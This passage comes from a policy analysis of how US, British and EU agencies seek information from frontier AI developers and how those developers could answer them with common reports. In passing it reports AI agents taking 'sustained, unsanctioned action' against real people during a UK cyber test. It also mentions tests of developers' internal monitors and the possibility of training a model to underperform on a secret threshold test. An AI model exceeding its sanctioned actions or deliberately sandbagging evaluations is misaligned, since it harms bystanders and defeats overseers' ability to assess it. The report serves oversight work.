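It is also unclear what the government decided. PYMNTS described the partners as organisations that the White House had approved, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials may therefore have been able to remove names from the list of partners, or they may only have received it. The White House later said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of the model. A company planning its next launch couldn't learn from this case which offices it has to satisfy.

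Altman spoke well of the process afterwards, and had already written that the executive order "gets the balance right". But OpenAI had also objected that the government's approach was not sustainable, according to CNN's Gold. Altman may have meant both the praise and the objection, since the 12 days were an annoyance but much better than what had happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI's smoother experience suggests that briefing officials before a launch helps, but two cases are limited evidence. The models were different, and OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor. The Center for American Progress argues that the implicit threat of restriction turned a voluntary process into licensing in practice. If so, developers will probably answer officials who can delay a release before they answer a CISA analyst with a more urgent question.

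### Should the NSA or CAISI lead?

Some officials want to route testing through the NSA. The obvious argument is that the NSA knows how foreign governments attack computer networks and can compare a model's abilities with secret information about real operations, which a company couldn't do itself. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, similarly told CNN that only the government can properly check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, but he saw this as a reason to use CAISI more.

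CAISI's supporters told CNN that it is the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry sees CAISI as its natural contact in government. CAISI has the agreements and experience, although its staff of roughly 30 is small for the job. A company with foreign customers may also prefer CAISI because some of those customers might distrust a model that a spy agency had examined.

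Within about a day of the executive order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed making CAISI the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that Lehane planned to press the president to give the evaluations to CAISI. Lehane also worried about the threshold for covered models, because a company couldn't tell how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA until it knew the threshold.

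The proposal went further than the order by requiring CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models before release, with no opt-out for companies. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If CAISI were understaffed, companies could release models before it had finished evaluating them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

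Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but no usable arrangements for combining them to evaluate a model. People need clearances, and agencies need permission to share data. Neither choice of lead agency would solve this problem. Khan thinks sharing such information may prove much harder than gathering it.

White House officials told CNN that it was right for several agencies to be involved, since AI affects so many industries. The Treasury understands banks better than CAISI, and CISA understands power stations better than the NSA. That is a good reason to give several agencies the information, but they don't all need to request it themselves. CAISI could arrange access and run the tests, with NSA staff joining for the classified parts, and the NSA's director could still decide whether a model was covered. The May agreements already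 allowed for most of this.

The Federation of American Scientists raised a different objection in a memo that appears in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It objects that the NSA both helps write the classified test and decides which models pass the threshold, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centres run the test and report to the NSA. It estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It accepts that the change would take extra time, and developers would also have one more organisation to deal with. That may be worth it if a wrong decision could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But even the low first-year estimate is twice CAISI's budget, and CAISI could do much of this work itself if it had the money.

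### Poor coordination and real disagreement

Better procedures would have prevented some of these problems. If the White House had told CAISI about its plans before 5 May, there would have been no notice to delete. If companies had known where to report a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model, Amazon wouldn't have had to choose a cabinet secretary to tell.

The export controls are harder to blame on poor coordination, since perfect coordination might have led to the same decision with fewer meetings for Anthropic. Anthropic said that the government had overreacted and lacked technical support for its case, but the officials who acted evidently thought the danger was serious. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

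The two causes are sometimes hard to separate. Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and allies in the White House thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Cairncross's complaint was about who should do the work, but an agreement on roles wouldn't have resolved Bessent's, which was about how dangerous the models were. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

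A lack of expertise made both problems worse. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to President Biden, told Politico that the government had not hired the specialists it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Khan blamed earlier dismissiveness about the risks. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, also criticised the government for failing to recruit and keep technical staff. Without such staff, officials have to rely more on what companies tell them, including about their competitors.

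### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Nvidia, but didn't plan to publish it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

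There is a good case for keeping the test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears most. The executive order classifies the test, presumably for reasons like these, but not the framework. Much of what the framework should contain, such as whom to contact and how long a review takes, would be of little use to an attacker.

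Secrecy causes the least trouble for the big companies, which have read the document. Even so, CNN found that people at AI companies were still confused about which types of models the government would review. Companies outside the meetings had no information to work from. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reported that critics feared Washington was quietly choosing who would get a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

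The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary arrangement was unlikely to attract Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models. Officials still need to know what these models can do, but they can test them without the developer's permission, as CAISI has already done with DeepSeek's. Agencies therefore don't need to send companies requests about them.

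Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that almost everything of interest was blacked out. The group then reached an agreement with the government about further documents. In early November, however, ONCD wrote that it would not produce key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

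In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Officials at agencies outside the process may not know either. A health department official who wanted to ask about a model's biological skills couldn't look up whether the framework allows the NSA to share what it has learned, and might reasonably email the company.

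### New leaders and an informal reporting line

By autumn, agencies were no longer dividing the work as the order had specified. The White House had set up the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later told companies to report incidents immediately. It did not include CISA, which the order had made one of the three leaders on frontier models. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. Those operators already know CISA, and the task force will need a contact they respond to if it learns that a model threatens power stations.

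CAISI was renamed CAISSI, in which "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISSI was still not publishing its research, and the head of NIST was serving as its acting director.

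Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also help with coordination, because a White House office could lend CAISSI the authority it lacks over other agencies. But companies can't point to an informal arrangement when another agency asks them for something CAISSI already has, and the arrangement may end when the people involved leave.

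Officials were leaving often. CAISI's director in the spring, Collin Burns, had lasted four days, and Fall had not stayed long either. Cairncross left ONCD on 19 November. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would take over temporarily. Four days later the job went instead to Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, while Davies waited for the Senate to confirm her, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton kept his intelligence and AI duties. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) called the result a leadership vacuum.

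Having one person in both jobs could help ONCD find out what the intelligence agencies already know before it approaches a company. But Clayton has little time for it, and the arrangement is due to end when Davies is confirmed.

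## Handling requests from several countries

The president can settle a disagreement between the NSA and CAISI, but nobody can settle one between the US and UK governments. A developer that receives conflicting requests from the two has to choose between them, and an American company will usually side with the US government, which can restrict its exports.

Secrecy rules differ too. The US government classifies its test of cyber capabilities, so a developer may not be allowed to tell British or European officials how its model scored. The legal force of a request also depends on who sends it.

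| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main testers or reviewers | NSA, CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
| Must the company cooperate? | Formally no | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before release, if the company agrees | Report due when the model reaches the EU market |
| What the public sees | Very little | Many test results | Summaries from the companies, where needed |

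### How UK AISI gets access

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that gaining this power would take new legislation. It relies on voluntary agreements instead. AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, along with research on how society can withstand AI risks. Axios reported Microsoft's agreement with CAISI on the same day, so the company took on two testing partners with overlapping interests at once.

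These agreements can give UK AISI more than a briefing would. It has tested unreleased models, some with their cyber safeguards switched off. It has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems, which gives it a view of internal use that few outsiders have. Companies also benefit, because UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

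UK AISI mainly provides expertise to the rest of the British government. It shares its work on cyber defence with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, and it ran a pilot study on productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. Other British bodies can apparently contact developers without going through it. The governor of the Bank of England, for example, approached Anthropic directly about Mythos. A British department that wants to know what a model can do should probably ask UK AISI first, but a developer can't assume that the department has done so.

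### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, much stronger powers over companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which is close to a briefing.

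If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can request access through the company's programming interface or request the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. European officials sought access to Mythos in May 2026, three months before they could fine anyone for refusing.

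The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. By comparison, California can fine a company $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

The EU revised parts of the Act in 2026. The deal negotiators reached in May postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI products that a developer builds on its own model.

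Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, the Act and the code together require signatories to send the AI Office:

- a notice within two weeks of learning that a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold
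- their safety framework, within five business days of adopting it
- a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it reaches the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report and the AI Office accepts that they are acting in good faith
- a first report on a serious incident, within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

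Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has to show in some other way that it does.

The EU will have two large gaps in what it learns. First, signatories may black out parts of a model report if national security law requires it, so the US government could keep a test result from the AI Office by classifying it. Second, the reporting duties apply only to models on the European market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations probably owes the AI Office no report on it, however dangerous the model is.

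### The White House's request in September 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received the model for testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

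Anthropic did share the model with American testers. METR, a non-profit, had ten business days of access before the release, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). So for a few weeks, METR knew more about one of the world's most capable hacking models than the British government's testers did.

The likely reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US had tested them. The request came from ONCD, which Cairncross still led. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy with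 "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic appeared to comply. It declined to comment to Politico, but it had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners quickly. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is less clear whether it complied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Those tests are hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new model, unless American agencies had already finished with GPT-6 Astra.

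The request came late for some models. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. UK AISI can test a public model like any other customer, but without the developer's help it gets the version with the safeguards on, and it couldn't get even that version of Mythos 5.1.

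ONCD's reasoning has some merit. A model that finds flaws in common software is dangerous until someone fixes them, and each additional tester adds a place from which the model could leak or escape. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described changes to make its tests more secure. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If Washington chose to protect American systems first, British defenders would have to wait while their own systems had the same flaws.

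On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the newspaper, says that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. It also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models UK AISI could test again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the outcome more cautiously, as permission for developers to share models without getting into trouble with the administration, which left them free to refuse.

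Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from its launch. They conclude that UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should also build up work that depends less on it, such as verification research and support for British companies that test AI.

### What Britain learned after the reversal

UK AISI had regained access by OpenAI's next major launch. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. It is unclear whether American agencies had finished their own tests by then.

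The result was close to what CISA wanted to know in the earlier example. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that rate is more than enough to justify warning power companies.

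CISA would still need to know the test conditions. A setup error gave the model more access at the start than UK AISI intended, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore can't show whether the model would escape detection in a real company. UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber requests after UK AISI had tested it. The company may have planned these safeguards anyway. The public did not get the results until 1 December, 18 days after the tests ended. That day, the NCSC also urged organisations to act. An American agency that needed the figure before the launch would have had to get it from OpenAI, from its own government's tests or privately from UK AISI, presumably with OpenAI's permission.

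### Agreements and joint tests between institutes

Britain and the United States already had an agreement that should have helped. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results that November and December.

The agreement didn't stop ONCD from making its request two and a half years later. The two institutes that signed it can't give orders to the White House or hand over a company's model. An agreement between the two governments would be harder to ignore. It would need to cover any American office that might intervene and limit how long one government may delay the other.

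UK AISI's newer agreements deal more with methods than with models. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers good practice in testing and sharing research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on safety and security in June, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul to discuss how to run evaluations. Sharing methods is easier because no developer has to approve it, but a German official who wants to know about an unreleased model still has to ask someone with access to it.

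Joint testing saves a developer the most work, because its researchers explain the model once and both governments start from the same facts. It is easiest with open models, such as China's Kimi K3, whose cyber skills UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed in July 2026. With a closed model, the main difficulty is the classified parts. Britain is better placed than most countries to handle these because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, which has worked closely with the NSA for decades, while the AI Office has no such relationship.

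Governments could also accept each other's results instead of repeating the tests. Several national institutes, and some testers in the United States, already use UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, so some of their results should be comparable. But two institutes can get different results with the same software, because UK AISI has found that a model's measured abilities change when testers let it use more computing power. UK AISI also said that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the simulated network, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. If CAISI reported that a model had failed such a test, UK AISI would need to know how long CAISI had let it try.

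The AI Office could use a British or American result as evidence, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the company had complied with European law. A government also can't accept results that another government won't share with it.

### American and British tests in sequence or in parallel

An agreed order of access would at least let companies plan. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing on 1 October. The US takes its full 30 days, Britain asks for 20, and the developer needs ten days at the end to fix what the testers find. Britain's 20 days and the ten days for fixes are assumptions.

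| | One after the other | In parallel | American head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tests | 1–30 October | 1–30 October | 1–30 October |
| British tests | 31 October–19 November | 1–20 October | 11–30 October |
| Fixes | 20–29 November | 31 October–9 November | 31 October–9 November |
| Release | 30 November | 10 November | 10 November |

Testing in parallel brings the release forward by 20 days. If three more countries each wanted 20 days, they would add 60 days to the sequential schedule and none to the parallel one. The European report is due on release either way, so it needn't cause a delay if the developer writes it during the tests.

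Fifty days of sequential testing would be long by current standards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one outside tester of biological risks got access on 26 October, 22 days before the launch. A company under competitive pressure might skip the British tests if they added almost three weeks.

The order also affects what each government tests. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of safeguards off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. If British tests began only after the American ones, UK AISI might receive a later version like this and never see the original problem. It would learn more about the model that the public will use, but the two governments couldn't compare their results as easily as they could if they tested the same version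 in parallel.

The drawback of parallel testing is that the developer's experts have to help two governments at once. Suppose the American tests take 30 hours of their time and the British ones 20, spread evenly over each window. Each government then needs seven hours a week, which makes 14 in total while the windows overlap, but the experts in the earlier example could spare only ten. If 60% of the British questions matched the American ones and the experts answered those only once, the total would fall to 9.8 hours, just within their limit.

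The head start in the last column might be the easiest version for the US government to accept. American agencies would see the model ten days before Britain, and the release date would stay the same. Ten days may not be enough to fix serious flaws in American systems, though, and ONCD could ask for more time if its testers found something alarming. Britain couldn't refuse the extension, but the developer could at least tell UK AISI that a model was waiting and when to expect it.

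## Answering many agencies with one report or one joint channel

A developer can write down what most government offices want to know and give them all the same answer, without waiting for governments to agree on who asks first. The easiest way to do this might take one employee a few days, while the most ambitious needs several competing companies to work together.

### What one company can do alone

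The simplest tool is a standing file of answers to recurring questions, which builds on the company's record of past answers. A developer might keep entries on how many people can copy its model weights, what it means by "internally deployed" and whom to call after an incident. Each entry needs an expiry date. A definition might last a year, but a test result is out of date as soon as the company changes the model.

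To save experts' time as well, the file should include technical answers that a researcher has already checked, such as the conditions of each cyber test.

The company can also refer officials to a published risk report or to its system card, the document that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. This takes almost no work, but officials may feel brushed off, as Casar did when OpenAI relied on public material. For the referral to be useful, the company has to identify the page, figure and model version, and state what the card leaves out. If CISA asks how often a model without safeguards broke into a network, and the card covers only the released version, the company still has to supply that number.

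A regular briefing for several agencies takes more work to arrange but less to deliver. A researcher who briefs ten agencies separately for an hour each spends ten hours, while a joint call might take an hour and a half. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that ONCD led similar calls with technology and cybersecurity leaders about the new models. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, joined the early calls but had little influence on the process, according to one source. Another source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". An agency can learn what a model can do from a group call without getting any say over what happens next.

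Regular briefings might also leave officials less surprised by new models. In June, Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that the hacking skills of the newest models had followed a long trend (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the big developers support, so he has some reason to make their models sound unsurprising. The Treasury also couldn't learn from one benchmark what a model could do to a bank. But an agency that had seen these scores charted every quarter would have known roughly what to expect.

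The company can't discuss classified results in a group briefing unless everyone present has clearance, so it may need a shorter closed session afterwards. If several companies meet officials together and advise them as a group, federal law may require an open meeting. The Department of Homeland Security ran a forum that was exempt from this rule until it closed the forum in March 2025. ExecutiveGov reports plans for a replacement.

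The Super Intelligence Force could host such briefings, though it would have to invite CISA, which isn't a member. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, has 120 days to finish its work and plans to engage with frontier developers. The group also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science and technology advisers. They will presumably want to question the same companies, so a joint briefing could serve both groups.

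### What goes into a common report

A company can write one common confidential report and give each recipient the parts it is allowed to see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a detailed report could contain. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the design reflects a developer's concerns as well as a regulator's.

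| Part | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training data, hardware, expected uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Safety tests, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Governments, other participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, staff screening | The same three groups |

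Who receives which information depends more on its commercial value than on its danger. In the biology version, governments, competitors and outside experts all receive the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, but only governments learn how well it designs experiments in general. The reasoning is that a competitor could profit from knowing how a company trained its model, but needs to know about dangers that its own models may share.

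Sharing one report with many agencies gives more people access to dangerous details. Kolt and colleagues therefore want recipients to have strong information security, and they would let a company give its most sensitive findings to only some agencies. They also admit that the parts of a report overlap. For example, a new way of making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also be a commercial secret.

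Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. A company could remove its name from the copies that go to competitors and experts, although readers might still guess which company it was from the tests. Governments would always see the company's name. To keep companies from dropping out, each could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as it took part in good faith.

The developer whose model broke into a simulated company network could build its report like this:

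1. It opens with a page of changes since the last report, such as new model versions, altered safeguards and corrected figures.
2. It puts the result, 9 successes in 20 attempts, in the section on risks, together with the test conditions.
3. It describes the safeguards, including any that failed.
4. It puts its data centre locations and next training run in the section for governments.
5. It removes that section before sending copies to other developers and experts.
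6. It adds a short annex for each agency with special questions. The NSA's might be classified.

Kolt and colleagues don't specify when companies should report. A company could report a set number of days before each release, or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, though a threshold is harder to define. Charnock and colleagues' rule for internal models would combine the two approaches by requiring a report after each significant change or every 90 days.

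A company could write a common report without any agency's help. In the earlier example, a 30% overlap cut the company's work from 1,200 hours a year to 916, including 40 hours of liaison with the agencies. Writing the report alone would save those 40 hours too. The saving disappears if agencies don't trust the report and request briefings anyway.

### Which legal duties one report could meet

Some of this material could also serve the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

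| Item | Where the company could reuse it | What it would still have to do separately |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three | Send it to the EU's AI Office |
| Tests and safeguards at release | California's public report and the EU's model report | Add confidential detail for the EU |
| Risks from internal use | California's and New York's quarterly summaries | Little for the EU, which asks less about internal models |
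| Facts of a serious incident | All three, if the incident qualifies in each | Apply three definitions and meet different deadlines |
| Computing power used in training | The EU's notice | Nothing for the states, which set thresholds but ask for no similar notice |
| Training data and methods | The EU's technical documentation | Nothing for the states' regular reports |

Descriptions are easy to reuse, but incident reports are harder because the company has to decide whether the event counts under each law. It could write one account of what happened and attach a different cover page for each authority. The first version would have to be ready by the earliest deadline, when the company may not yet know the cause. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume a finished investigation produce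 unreliable reports. The first notice should therefore give only the known facts, and the company can send every authority the same update later.

Lawmakers can make it easier for developers to answer several agencies with one report. California's SB 53 lets the state accept a report filed under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident report, but no such federal rule exists yet.

### Duplicate reports of cyber incidents

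American companies have faced overlapping rules for reporting cyberattacks for years. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies had 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, and that agencies had proposed seven more. A single attack on a large company could trigger several of them, with different deadlines. Bank regulators require notice of a serious incident within 36 hours, while health-privacy rules allow up to 60 days to report a large data breach.

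The department proposed a shared definition of a reportable incident, a standard 72-hour deadline and a model form. The form would collect the facts that almost every agency wants, such as who suffered the attack, when it happened and what it disrupted. Each agency could then add its own questions. The department also suggested looking into a single website for filing reports.

Agencies were free to ignore the model form, and many of their deadlines come from laws or regulations that a form can't change. The main hope for a single report was a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires operators of essential services to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours. A company may skip this report if it has already sent substantially similar information, in a similar time, to another agency that has an agreement with CISA to share reports.

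The duty can't begin until CISA issues a final rule. Industry groups complained that its 2024 draft covered too much, and ExecutiveGov reports that the administration delayed the rule until May 2026. Companies therefore went at least four years after the law passed without the common deadline it was meant to set. In November the White House task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

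The cyber experience is a reason to agree on a form for AI early. Aligning the incident rules of California, New York and the EU would be difficult, but much easier than aligning 45 sets of rules after each agency has built its own system. The cyber experience also suggests that a good form achieves little unless agencies accept it in place of their own and share what they receive.

### Stale reports and buried facts

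Standard reports can go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks later, so a quarterly report could miss a whole model. An agency still relying in November on a summer report about GPT-5.6 Sol would not have expected GPT-6.2 Astra to break into UK AISI's simulated network on every attempt.

A long report can also make important results hard to find. METR received 212 benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1. A specialist can work through that many, but a busy official could easily miss the two or three that matter. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that vague sharing schemes can overwhelm recipients with "low-value noise".

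Worse, a form covers only what its designers thought of. Few would have included a question about 1,200 agents coordinating through an improvised message board. A company could therefore answer every question honestly and still leave officials unaware of its biggest problem. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that specific regulatory rules are easier to enforce but date quickly and can encourage box-ticking.

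The best reply to the critics is that if the report covers routine matters, such as the model version, the test conditions and the main results, officials can spend the briefing asking what surprised the researchers. This is convincing as long as the briefings continue, but a company that sent the report and then declined to talk would prove the critics right.

The page of changes helps with stale figures. The form could also end with an open question about anything important it didn't cover, which would help with unexpected issues. A company can still answer "nothing", but it would later find it harder to explain why it hadn't disclosed a known problem.

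### The Frontier Model Forum as a contact point

Companies could also answer governments through a shared organisation. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could act as a point of contact for national security agencies and so reduce its members' work.

The Frontier Model Forum already has a system for sharing information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A March 2025 agreement allows them to share information about model weaknesses, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that in the first year they shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It says this has made members' models safer but gives no figures.

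If a jailbreak worked on several companies' models, for example, CISA could ask the Forum once instead of approaching each developer. For a single company's test result, the Forum would have to ask that company, which would add a step and probably a delay.

The agreement also leaves out much of what governments ask about, such as computing plans and how many employees can copy a model's weights. Members may use what they receive for nine listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Answering government questions isn't one of them, so a member would presumably need permission to pass a competitor's finding to CISA.

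In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. The following month, its director, Meserole, urged policymakers in testimony to strengthen existing channels, including developers' direct links with CAISI, instead of creating new ones. The Forum therefore does not seem to be trying to become the industry's main point of contact with government.

The Forum also lacks some important companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI and Nvidia among the signatories of the September commitments, but neither was on Meserole's list of members in June. Chinese developers aren't members either. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which might eventually bring in xAI. Until then, an agency that relied on the Forum would have to contact the missing companies itself.

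Competition law limits what members can tell one another. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an exchange of future prices or release plans can help prove such an agreement. Sharing a jailbreak carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted many of these exchanges from antitrust law, but EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 the act was close to expiring.

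That exemption was written for signs of cyberattacks and defences against them. It doesn't clearly cover a warning that an unreleased model can help design a biological virus. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. The Forum could avoid some of the risk by collecting each company's answer separately and passing it to the government without showing it to other members. This would suit questions about computing plans, which competitors have no good reason to see.

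Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. But a federal agency supervises that authority. Officials would have less reason to rely on answers from an AI body that the government could not inspect. Its three founders would also cover even less of the industry than the Forum does.

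### The planned AI information-sharing centre

CSET also mentioned a more ambitious option, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI. Many industries have an ISAC, through which companies warn one another about attacks and exchange intelligence with the government. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and ONCD, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

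Progress has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Andersen called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would finish. That appears to be the latest public update on it. The Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, which Trump ordered in June, has since taken on part of the same subject.

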